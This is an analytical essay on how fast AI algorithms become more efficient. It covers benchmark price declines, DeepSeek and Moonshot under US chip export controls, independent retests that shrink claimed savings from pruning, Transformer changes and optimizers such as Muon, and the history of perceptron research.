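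Scoring by FLOP count also removed a commercial motive, because the count is the same on every chip and a hardware company can't use it to show that its product is better. A calculated score is less fun to beat than a measured time. In the speedrun, an entrant can run the code that holds the current record, change a line and see within minutes whether the change helped.

DAWNBench allows a fairer comparison because the same organizers ran several tasks at once. Google, Intel, Alibaba and Huawei competed to train ImageNet classifiers. The contest scored its question-answering task, SQuAD, on time and cost in the same way, but so few people entered that Coleman and colleagues left it out of their analysis. Customers and researchers already watched ImageNet, so a record there was worth more.

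Announcing a cost target therefore isn't enough to speed up progress. Contests also tend to attract many entrants when progress was likely anyway, because people join when they expect to find improvements. The gains in DAWNBench and the speedrun are therefore probably larger than an efficiency target would produce for an arbitrary task.

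## Commercial cost pressure and limited access to chips

Companies that sell access to AI models compete on price, so they are under constant pressure to lower their costs. Chinese companies are under additional pressure because US export controls limit which chips they can buy. If the goal-directed account is right, both pressures should make algorithms more efficient.

### The falling price of a given score

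*The Price of Progress*, by Hans Gundlach and three colleagues at MIT (published November 2025, revised March 2026), measures how quickly the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls. The team multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, taken from archived web pages. The data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and cover science questions (GPQA Diamond), competition mathematics (a mock version of the AIME exam) and software repairs (SWE-bench Verified).

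The main analysis left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score, and fitted

ln(price) = b₀ + b₁ × ln(score / (1 − score)) + b₂ × t

where price is the cost of running the whole benchmark, score is the share of questions the model gets right and t is time in years. The coefficient b₂ gives the yearly change in price at a fixed score. A b₂ of −1.67, for example, means that the price falls 5.3-fold a year.

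| Benchmark | All models | Open models | Open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 4.6× (2.2–9.6) | 3.2× (1.5–6.8) |
| Mock AIME | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) | 4.7× (1.9–11.3) | 3.3× (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× (0.7–32) | – | – |

The ranges are 90% intervals. The second column is meant to remove the effect of competition. Anyone can download an open model and sell access to it, so providers can't charge much more than their costs, and falling prices should mostly reflect better technology. To remove the effect of hardware, the team assumed the same computation gets 30% cheaper every year. The remaining gain of about threefold a year is their estimate of algorithmic progress, which includes better training data and distillation.

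The hardware correction may be slightly too large. Its source reports that performance per dollar improves about 30% a year, which lowers cost by only 23%. Using the 23% figure would raise the estimate to about 3.5×. The choice of models matters much more. When the team included every open model instead of only the best offers, the price of a given GPQA score fell just 1.2-fold a year, less than the hardware correction. The team argues that buyers choose the best offers and that other models may be designed for different goals, such as speed. The threefold estimate therefore applies to the best offers, not to the typical model.

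Tadepalli used the 3.2× figure, which comes from a regression with only 35 data points, in his simulations of AI systems improving themselves. The results depended heavily on the rate of efficiency progress. A self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest progress, but never in the slowest fifth.

Newer price estimates differ widely. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks fell 13-fold a year. In an extreme example, the price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell 725-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI reasoning model in January 2025 to $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna. That works out to more than 80-fold a year.

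*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses a price index like those that statistical agencies use for computers. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the list price per token, adjusted for capability, fell only about 1.7-fold a year (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4). Nearly all of the fall came when new models arrived, because companies rarely changed the prices of existing ones. The index didn't fall at all from January to July 2026.

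Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model at each score, while Zhu's index covers the whole market, including models that few cost-conscious buyers would choose. Zhu also measures price per token, but newer models may need more or fewer tokens to finish a task. When Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task, the data were too limited to establish a decline or test the 13-fold estimate.

### Why price is a poor guide to efficiency

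A price can fall without any saving in compute. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, which competitors then force down. One reader of their article pointed out that investors are covering large losses at AI companies, so part of the fall may come from selling below cost. Chip prices can also fall without any improvement in the hardware. Epoch AI describes Nvidia's margin on its chips as relatively high, and a cut in that margin would look like better hardware.

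Companies can also make a model cheaper to run by spending more on training. In the scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues, a model with 5.2 billion parameters trained on 323 billion tokens has the same loss as one with 2.6 billion parameters trained on about 780 billion tokens. The smaller model costs about half as much to run but takes 20% more compute to train. If a company switched to it and halved its price, the price data would show a twofold improvement even though the algorithm hadn't changed.

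Longer answers can raise costs even when the price per token falls. If the price per token halves but a new model writes ten times as many tokens, each answer costs five times as much. *The Price of Progress* accounts for this by measuring the cost of running whole benchmarks. It finds that the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the price of reaching any given score fell. About half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond was associated with spending more on inference.

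Average prices also depend on what people buy. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reports that by October two indexes of token prices had fallen 54% and 48% from their peaks earlier in the year. Customers had switched to cheaper open models, and OpenAI and Anthropic had cut their prices. People were also using more AI agents, which repeatedly process much of the same text, and providers charge less for text they have already processed and stored. Better algorithms account for only part of the fall in prices.

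### How companies make models cheaper to run

Distillation trains a small model (the student) on the output of a larger one (the teacher). If the developer has full access to the teacher, the student can also learn from the probability the teacher gives each possible next token, which is more informative than the single next token in ordinary text. A student with a tenth of the teacher's parameters does about a tenth of the arithmetic per token, so it costs less to run. Developers can also have other reasons to distill a model. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, said it distilled one of its reasoning models into DeepSeek-V3 to improve V3's reasoning.

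Lower numerical precision means storing each number with fewer bits. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up about 1,340 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 670 gigabytes at 8 bits. During inference, chips spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory, so using fewer bits per parameter makes inference faster. Recent chips also multiply 8-bit numbers faster than 16-bit ones. The drawback is rounding error, because 8 bits can represent only 256 values. Developers reduce this error by giving each block of numbers its own scale and keeping sensitive calculations at higher precision. DeepSeek said it used 8-bit numbers in training to reduce costs. The number of operations stays the same, however, so a measure based on FLOP would show no gain.

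A model also has to store information about the text it has already read. At each layer, a Transformer computes a key and a value for every token, which later tokens use to draw on the earlier text. Storing these keys and values avoids recomputing them for each new token, but the memory they take up grows with the length of the conversation and the number of users. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, notes that long conversations with agents strain the chips' fast memory, so operators have to move some of the stored data elsewhere.

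DeepSeek's solution, multi-head latent attention, stores a short summary of each token instead of its full keys and values:

summary = W₁ × token

keys = W₂ × summary, values = W₃ × summary

Here, "token" is the list of numbers that represents the token at that layer, and W₁, W₂ and W₃ are matrices that the model learns in training. In an invented example, a layer has 100 attention heads, each with a 100-number key and a 100-number value, so ordinary attention stores 20,000 numbers per token. A summary of 500 numbers, plus a separate key of 50 numbers to record word order, would be about 36 times smaller. DeepSeek says it aimed for efficient inference, and it reports performance comparable to ordinary attention.

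### DeepSeek's training costs

DeepSeek is close to a natural experiment, because the US government limited its access to chips for reasons that had little to do with the company's research. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower connections between chips to comply with the export controls of the time.

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the full training took 2.788 million chip-hours. Pretraining took 2.664 million, extending the model to longer texts took 119,000, and the later stages took 5,000. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the total is $5.576 million. This figure estimates the cost of repeating the final run, not what DeepSeek spent to develop the model. It excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data, and presumably also the cost of training the reasoning model that V3 learned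 from.

The report credits several techniques, with different aims:

| Technique | How it works | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-head latent attention | Stores a short summary of each token | Efficient inference |
| Mixture of experts | Uses 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters on each token | Cheaper training |
| 8-bit training | Stores and multiplies smaller numbers | Faster training, less memory |
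| Overlapping communication with computation | Chips calculate while they exchange data | Efficient training |
| New load balancing | Sends fewer tokens to overloaded experts by adjusting a bias after each step | Avoiding the loss of quality from older balancing methods |
| Predicting several tokens ahead | Gives the model more to learn from each passage | Better performance |
| Distillation from a reasoning model | Trains V3 on the other model's reasoning | Better reasoning |

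Reducing cost was clearly a major goal, which fits the goal-directed account. We would also expect a company whose chips have slow connections to hide the time they spend communicating. But researchers elsewhere had already developed mixture of experts and low-precision training, and a company with plenty of chips would also want to use those chips well.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard scaling formulas to a model of this kind and predicted that training would take about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the figure reported for DeepSeek's V3. The formulas don't predict the model's performance, so we can't use them to judge whether DeepSeek got unusually good results for that amount of compute.

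### Scarcity or an existing trend

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be accelerating China's progress, because engineers there were finding ways to use limited compute more efficiently. This is an induced-innovation argument in which US export controls make compute scarce.

Amodei (2025), in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, replied that V3 was "an expected point" on an existing trend. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, and he was arguing for stricter export controls. He estimated that the cost of a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as the leading American ones should by then have cost three to four times less. He also thought V3 was weaker than those models, which he estimated should roughly halve its cost again. By his estimates, it would have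 been normal for V3 to cost about eight times less to train than they did. But he accepted that V3 had cost much less than American models of similar performance, which he said were 7 to 10 months older.

Whether V3 was ahead of the trend depends on the baseline. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Llama 3.1-405B took 30.84 million hours on the better H100 chips, 11 times as many as V3, and performed about as well or worse. Llama came out only five months before V3. If efficiency improves threefold a year, five months should bring a gain of about 1.6×, so V3 looks far ahead of the trend. But Llama 3.1-405B may have been unusually inefficient, as the debate over catch-up progress showed. V3 looks much more ordinary when compared with models from Amodei's own company. Epoch AI also considered V3 one example of a long-running trend, even though it used Llama as the comparison.

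To separate the effect of a chip shortage from the general trend, we would need to compare laboratories that have similar staff, data and goals but different access to chips. Meta had far more chips than DeepSeek, but the two companies differ in too many other ways for a comparison of one model from each to be conclusive. A better test would follow several laboratories from before export controls began. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given score fell threefold a year at all of them before the controls, then fivefold a year at the restricted laboratories and fourfold at the others. The shortage would then account for only a factor of 1.25 a year, and the general trend would account for the rest.

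Nobody has done this comparison, but the American companies give some idea of what it might show. Anthropic's computing bill came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, yet Kaplan attributes most of the company's recent progress to better algorithms. A big budget evidently doesn't remove the incentive to save compute, probably because any compute saved can go towards a better model. Epoch AI expected DeepSeek's main changes to V3's architecture to help even at the largest scales, so richer companies had reason to adopt them too.

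### Chinese developers in 2026

Moonshot, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, reports that the model approached the performance of leading American systems despite comparatively limited compute. The limits on Moonshot's chips may not have been very tight, which would weaken Kimi K3 as a second case of scarcity producing efficiency. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused the company of acquiring servers with restricted GB300 chips and using others in Thailand. Moonshot didn't respond to requests for comment. Evasion of chip restrictions may be widespread, since Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers brought $3 billion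 of chips into China through Malaysia.

Kratsios also said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale. If so, Kimi K3's performance depended partly on compute that Anthropic had paid for, and comparing the two companies' training runs would exaggerate Moonshot's efficiency. Any company catching up to a competitor can benefit from distillation, whether or not it is short of chips.

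Moonshot has sought more chips as well as greater efficiency. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company planned a significantly larger successor and wanted more of Nvidia's advanced chips for it. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) reports that by early November the company was looking for remote access to chips in Europe. US law didn't restrict such access then, but a rule that took effect on November 19 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

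Moonshot's efforts to get more chips suggest that it would expect to release major models less often if it lost its overseas Nvidia chips. It doesn't seem to expect a shortage to produce enough efficiency to make up for them. DeepSeek's chief executive had similarly said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money.

Losing those chips might still push Moonshot to find some savings. Suppose three quarters of its compute comes from overseas. Without it, the same work would take four times as long, so if the gap between major releases only doubled, Moonshot would have made up the other factor of two through better methods, smaller models or domestic chips. If only half of its compute comes from overseas, a doubled gap would mean it had made up nothing. In either case, scarcity might speed up the search for savings but slow the release of better models, because researchers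 also need chips to test their ideas.

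## Independent tests of proposed efficiency methods

Researchers have published many methods for making neural networks more efficient to train or run, and their papers usually report large gains. When other researchers test these methods under equal conditions, most of the gains shrink and some disappear.

### Pruning

Pruning removes parameters from a trained network so that it is smaller and needs less compute to run. Most methods train the network, score each parameter (often by its absolute value), set the lowest-scoring ones to zero, and train a little more to recover the lost accuracy. Researchers have worked on pruning since the late 1980s, and interest surged in the 2010s.

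Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, reviewed 81 papers to find the best pruning method but couldn't identify one. The papers used 49 datasets and 132 network designs, and the most common pairing of the two appeared in only 22 papers. More than a quarter of the papers compared their method with no other pruning method, and another quarter compared it with just one.

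Papers didn't even use the same units to measure computation. Three papers' estimates of the operations AlexNet needs to process one image were 371 million, 724 million and 1.5 billion. A pruned AlexNet that needs 371 million operations could therefore represent anything from no saving to a fourfold saving, depending on which estimate is used for the original.

Where the results overlapped, newer pruning methods weren't consistently better than older ones. Differences in the extra training after pruning changed the results almost as much as the choice of method did. Some researchers had unknowingly reinvented methods from 1989.

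Pruning can often shrink a network a lot with little loss of accuracy, but it generally helped less than switching to a better design. Blalock and colleagues also released ShrinkBench, a free tool for standardized pruning tests, and used it to prune more than 800 networks. The ranking of methods depended on the network, the amount of pruning and the measure of efficiency. For example, choosing which parameters to remove across the whole network gave better accuracy for a given size, while choosing layer by layer gave better accuracy for a given number of FLOP.

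Three years after the tool came out, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2023) reported in *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* that researchers still didn't agree on what counted as a fair comparison, and that several papers had used badly chosen training settings.

### Changes to the Transformer

By 2021 researchers had proposed dozens of improvements to the Transformer, but the most widely used models included few of them. To find out why, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 of them in one codebase for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* They started from a model with 223 million parameters, kept the training settings fixed, and roughly matched each version to the starting model in either parameters or FLOP. They then tested each version on text prediction, three language tasks and translation.

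Most of the changes that Narang and colleagues tested made no meaningful difference. Those that helped were mainly small ones such as SwiGLU and RMSNorm, ones that made the model bigger or slower, and ones invented in the codebase the team was using. The last group suggests that a method's benefit can depend on details of the code around it. Bugs are a less likely explanation for the methods that didn't help, because the team asked the inventors of 12 methods to check its code, and all six who replied said it was correct.

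Keeping the settings fixed could still be unfair to a new design, so Narang and colleagues tried 25 other configurations of the Universal Transformer. It had reached a loss of 2.40, compared with 2.18 for the ordinary Transformer. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 of the 25 still underperformed.

SwiGLU and RMSNorm have become standard in open models such as Llama and Qwen. Gundlach and colleagues found modest gains from both in their ablations, but other people can reproduce those gains.

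Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes (their count of 20 includes the unmodified model). They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens and averaged the scores on 12 benchmarks. They also trained the unmodified model three times from different random starting points to measure how much scores vary by chance. Six changes seemed to help, six did harm, and seven made no detectable difference. Only two of the improvements, Softpick and HybridNorm, passed a stricter test that corrects for the number of comparisons. All three attempts to train a 3-billion-parameter model with HybridNorm then failed.

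The results at 3 billion parameters are more encouraging than the paper's title suggests. Seven of the more promising changes, including Softpick, all beat the unmodified model by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points. But Zhao and colleagues trained the unmodified model only once at this size, so one unlucky run could have made all seven look good.

### Training methods under a fixed time budget

In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) tested six methods for faster training. Two sometimes train only part of the network, two skip examples that seem uninformative, and two, Lion and Sophia, are optimizers. They trained versions of two older language models, BERT and T5, for 6, 12 or 24 hours. To compare runs on different machines, they multiplied the number of training steps by the time a step takes on one reference machine.

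After 24 hours of training, none of the six methods clearly improved on ordinary training for language tasks. The best, layer stacking, trains a shallow network and then copies its layers to make a deeper one. On T5, it scored 38.9 after 6 hours, against 34.2 for ordinary training, but after 24 hours it scored 38.9 against 39.5. It could still be useful when training time is very short.

Kaddour and colleagues traced some of the original efficiency claims to how the learning rate was scheduled. A network usually performs best once its learning rate has fallen almost to zero. Suppose a new method and an old one are both set to run for 100,000 steps, which takes the new method 12 hours and the old one 24. If researchers compare them at 12 hours, the old method is only halfway through its learning rate schedule and looks worse than it should. A fair test would give the old method a schedule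 that ends at 12 hours.

### Optimizers against a tuned baseline

The most thorough test so far is of optimizers. AdamW was the standard choice for language models for years, and a series of papers claimed to beat it by a factor of 1.4 to 2. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten alternatives with an AdamW baseline tuned as carefully as they were. The models had 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters and were trained on one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of text (about 20 tokens per parameter).

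They tuned each optimizer in three stages:

1. In six small setups, they varied one setting at a time. For AdamW, these were the learning rate, batch size, length of the warm-up, weight decay (which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step) and four others. They kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until nothing helped.
2. They identified the settings whose best values changed with scale, and retuned only those in six larger setups.
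3. They fitted a formula to the 12 results to predict the best settings for 1.2 billion parameters. They checked it with a full search for AdamW at that size, and the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss.

These adjustments matter. In one search, a longer warm-up and a smaller batch cut AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263.

To measure a speed-up, Wen and colleagues fitted a curve to AdamW's results for each model size:

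L = αD^(−B) + β

where L is the loss, D is the number of training tokens, and α, B and β are fitted constants. They used the curve to find how many tokens AdamW would need to match the new optimizer's loss, and divided that by the number the new optimizer had used.

| Optimizer | Claimed speed-up | Measured, up to 520 million parameters | Measured, 1.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2× | 1.3–1.4× | About 1.1× |
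| Soap | 1.4× | 1.3–1.4× | About 1.1× |
| Mars | 2× | Under 1.2× | – |
| Cautious AdamW | 2× | Under 1.2× | – |
| Sophia | 2× | No significant gain | – |

Soap's claim held up best in the smaller models, and its inventors were among the few who had tuned AdamW separately. Sophia's inventors had also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their code didn't fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate unusually low.

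A speed-up of 1.1× may bring no benefit in practice, because it measures only the reduction in tokens, and Muon and Soap do extra work at each step. If that work makes each step take 10% longer, it cancels the speed-up. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon's average benchmark score was also no better than AdamW's (66.98 against 67.15). Wen and colleagues extrapolated the trend and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

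### How an untuned baseline creates a twofold saving

Several of the papers with inflated claims had taken their AdamW settings from GPT-3. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in those settings made AdamW up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters.

To see how this produces a false saving, suppose that well-tuned AdamW follows the curve L = 2.46 + 1.24/D^0.28, with D in billions of tokens. With a learning rate that is too low, it needs twice as many tokens to reach any given loss. Now somebody invents an optimizer that is exactly as good as AdamW, and tunes it well:

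| Optimizer | Learning rate | Tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | Too low | 4 billion | 3.48 |
| New optimizer | Well chosen | 2 billion | 3.48 |
| AdamW | Well chosen | 2 billion | 3.48 |

A paper that includes only the first two runs will report a twofold saving, but the third run shows that the new optimizer saves nothing. In general, the reported saving is the real saving multiplied by the speedup from tuning the baseline, so a real saving of 1.4× is reported as 2× if tuning would have made the baseline 1.43 times faster.

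In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) measured the savings from a proposed change to Muon's weight decay. The change saved a factor of 1.52 when both versions used the same settings, and a factor of 1.03 after Xin tuned each version separately.

### Muon on larger models

Later tests conflict on whether Muon's advantage shrinks as models grow. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a steady gain of about 1.4× from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. It argues that earlier tests used poor settings for Muon in larger models. In its experiments, adjusting Muon's learning rate and weight decay by a rule that suits AdamW reduced the gain at 1.4 billion parameters to less than 1.1×.

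That could explain the decline that Wen and colleagues saw, because they had retuned only Muon's learning rate in larger models, not its weight decay. Their follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), is consistent with this explanation. They again measured a gain of only about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters, but the gain rose to 20–30% when they held the overall size of each parameter matrix constant instead of relying on weight decay.

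Small tuning errors matter this much because loss falls slowly as compute increases. Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute, which is about the size of the entire disputed gain.

Other tests from 2026 mostly find a real gain of less than twofold. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) estimates that AdamW needs 1.55 times as much compute as Muon, a ratio that changes little across the range the paper covers. In *LoopTitan* (2026), AdamW needed 1.53 times as many tokens as Muon in short runs and 1.39 times as many in longer ones.

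The largest language models in these comparisons come from NVIDIA. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active on each token, and Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW. This counts against the prediction that Muon would fall behind at 7 billion parameters. The size of the saving is still uncertain, because in the 72-billion-parameter comparison Muon used batches twice as large as AdamW's and, unlike AdamW, built up to them gradually. Benchmark results were also mixed. Muon scored higher on coding (63.5 against 59.0) but lower on mathematics (80.8 against 84.0).

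### Why false savings are common

Inventors usually tune their own method for longer than its rival, a problem that AlgoPerf's rules address. This isn't necessarily dishonest, because the inventor has to find settings that make the new method work at all, while AdamW already has standard settings.

Which method wins can also depend on whether they are compared using equal data or equal training time. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, trained small language models and found that Muon did better than AdamW with equal data but worse with equal time. Muon's updates took up more than half of the training time in their basic implementation. That share should be much smaller in large models with better code, but the slowdown can still matter. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tested diffusion models, a type of image and video generator, with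 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon was better per step at every size, but its slower steps cancelled some or all of its advantage in training time.

Most researchers can train only small models, and a gain found there may be specific to that scale. The test setup can matter as much as model size. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), another careful comparison, ranked Mars above Muon, while Wen and colleagues found the reverse. They think this is mainly because the benchmarking paper's most thorough tests used much smaller batches.

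Finally, researchers get little credit for showing that a method doesn't work. Suppose 19 groups each test a useless idea, and each has a 5% chance of seeing an improvement by luck. The chance that at least one group does is 62%, and any group that does is the most likely to publish. Corrections also spread slowly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still gave Muon's gain as roughly twofold, nine months after Wen and colleagues had measured a much smaller one.

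### What small public tests can miss

Small tests can also understate a method's value, because some methods help only at large scale. In Xin's experiments, the share of the gain that remained after tuning rose from 10% to 21% as the models grew from about 2 million to 15 million active parameters. Khona and colleagues found that AdamW got worse with very large batches while Muon stayed stable. Developers need large batches to spread training over many chips, so this advantage would hardly show up on a single machine. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some changes that failed in their tests had worked for their inventors in far larger models. They tested only a simplified version of one of these changes, HyperConnections.

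Large developers may also have better evidence than the published papers. They can afford bigger tests, and they lose real money if a claimed saving is false. DeepSeek and Microsoft have since joined Moonshot and Zhipu in using Muon for large models, which suggests that these companies' private tests favored it. But their choices don't show how much compute it saved, and leading labs make mistakes too, as with the Kaplan rule.

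### Papers and accumulated savings

These results weaken any version of the by-product account in which savings simply accumulate as researchers publish. Wen and colleagues list ten optimizers with claimed speed-ups of 1.4× to 3×, but the best measured gain over well-tuned AdamW was about 1.4×. Multiplying the claims gives more than 1,000×. Nobody expects rival optimizers to combine that way, but judging progress by the number of papers and their claims would still greatly overstate it.

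The goal-directed account also needs to be qualified. Most of the people who worked on pruning and optimizers were explicitly trying to reduce costs, yet they still reported savings that weren't real. Requiring each new method to beat the best existing one on the same test seems to matter more. The NanoGPT speedrun has this requirement, and a company can apply it privately by keeping one well-tuned training recipe and changing it only when a new method beats it. Pruning had no such test, and Blalock and colleagues couldn't determine how much progress the field had made in three decades of research.

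## Neural networks before 2012: a direction that stalled twice

Research on neural networks, of which pruning is one small part, has stalled twice. Most researchers left the field in the 1960s, returned in the 1980s and gradually left again in the 1990s, although today's leading AI systems developed from the networks they abandoned. The first stall is unusually well documented, but much of the evidence comes from people who took part. For example, Newell (1983), a founder of the rival approach, warned readers of his history that he was "a partisan".

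### What a perceptron can't compute

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist, announced the perceptron in 1958 with the Office of Naval Research (ONR), which funded it. His Mark I machine had a 20-by-20 grid of light sensors, 512 association units that each looked at up to 40 sensors, and eight output units. The wiring from sensors to association units was fixed. Each output unit followed the rule

output = 1 if w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … > θ, otherwise 0

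where each a is 1 if an association unit is active and 0 if not, the w's are adjustable weights, and θ is a threshold. Whenever the machine gave a wrong answer, a learning procedure adjusted the weights. Rosenblatt showed that if any set of weights could do the task, this procedure would find one in a finite number of steps.

For some tasks, no such weights exist. The simplest is exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. If the inputs feed directly into one output unit, the weights have to meet four conditions:

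- Neither input on: 0 ≤ θ
- Only the first on: w₁ > θ
- Only the second on: w₂ > θ
- Both on: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ can't be negative, 2θ ≥ θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the fourth condition.

An extra unit between the inputs and the output, called a hidden unit, solves the problem. Give it weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, so that it turns on only when both inputs are on. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5, a weight of 1 on each input and a weight of −2 on the hidden unit:

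| Inputs | Hidden unit | Sum at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

A real perceptron could compute exclusive-or if it happened to have an association unit wired to both inputs. Exclusive-or is the two-input case of parity, which is whether an odd number of points on a grid are on. Minsky and Papert (1969) proved in *Perceptrons* that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one association unit is connected to every point on the grid. To tell whether a figure on a 100-by-100 grid is all in one piece, a perceptron needs units that are each connected to many hundreds of points.

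One of their proofs shows that a perceptron cannot always tell whether a figure is connected if each of its units sees only a small patch. The proof starts with a long figure in two pieces. A change at the left end joins the pieces, so it must raise the perceptron's total above the threshold. A different change at the right end also joins them, so it must do the same. Making both changes leaves the figure in two pieces, but no patch covers both ends, so the perceptron adds the two increases and wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

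Minsky and Papert also complained that perceptrons did well on very simple problems but much worse on harder ones, and that making them bigger or running them longer usually didn't help much. More compute was of little use without a way to train hidden units.

Minsky and Papert proved nothing as general about networks with more adjustable layers. Near the end of *Perceptrons*, they stated their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. They acknowledged that someone might find a good learning theorem for such networks.

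### Whether the critique caused the stall

In a common account, the book caused the stall. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a set of course notes, says it "nearly killed" neural network research, though the notes also mention other causes. Minsky said in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and that the book "put a stop to those". Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, admitted to "some hostility" and to a concern that research funds were being wasted on perceptrons, but thought that people had read the book as proving much more than it did.

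The dates don't fit this story well. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a doctoral thesis based on publications and interviews, shows that researchers knew about the main problem years earlier. A 1961 review used exclusive-or as an example and noted that nobody had a general way to train intermediate layers. Rosenblatt put the same difficulty on a list of 15 open problems in 1962.

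Two of the three American groups that Olazaran studied had left neural network research before the book came out. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford failed to train multilayer networks and turned to adaptive filters, where its learning rule was very successful. Engineers later used the rule in modems and to cancel echoes on telephone lines. A group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) ran short of money and ideas around 1965 and switched to building a robot using symbolic AI, which relies on explicit rules and representations.

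These explanations for leaving are mostly recollections from 1989 or later, and the details can be wrong. Widrow remembered a colleague leaving for Intel in 1965 or 1966, but Intel was founded in 1968. A 1965 book by Nils Nilsson of the SRI group supports the main point, though, because it said that no efficient rule existed for fully training a layered machine.

Two men gave conflicting accounts of Rosenblatt's funding, though neither blamed the book. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at ONR, recalled that ONR could offer around $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. He was sure that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book appeared. But at a memorial in 1971, a Cornell colleague said that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until a new law required military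 research to have a military use.

Even if the book appeared too late to have started the stall, its authors may have contributed to it. Minsky had argued publicly against perceptrons since the late 1950s and had consulted for the SRI group, and one of his former students taught that group the main programming language of symbolic AI. Olazaran thinks these arguments were already having an effect by the mid-1960s.

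In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) argues that the proofs came to look conclusive because symbolic AI was becoming established, with its own funding and authorities, and treating the proofs as conclusive helped justify its position. In a 1970 review, Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied that people can't see at a glance whether a photograph has an odd number of dots either, and that multilayer networks were still mostly unexplored. But few researchers were left to explore them, and Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

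The lack of a training method probably started the decline, since it stopped even people who believed in neural networks. The critique then made it harder for the field to recover.

### The researchers who stayed

The stall mostly affected AI research in the United States. Other researchers kept working on neural networks, often in work closer to neuroscience. They included Teuvo Kohonen and Christoph von der Malsburg in Europe, Stephen Grossberg and James Anderson in the United States, and Shun-ichi Amari and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan. In 1980 Fukushima published the neocognitron, a layered network for recognizing shapes and a forerunner of the image classifiers that Hernandez and Brown studied.

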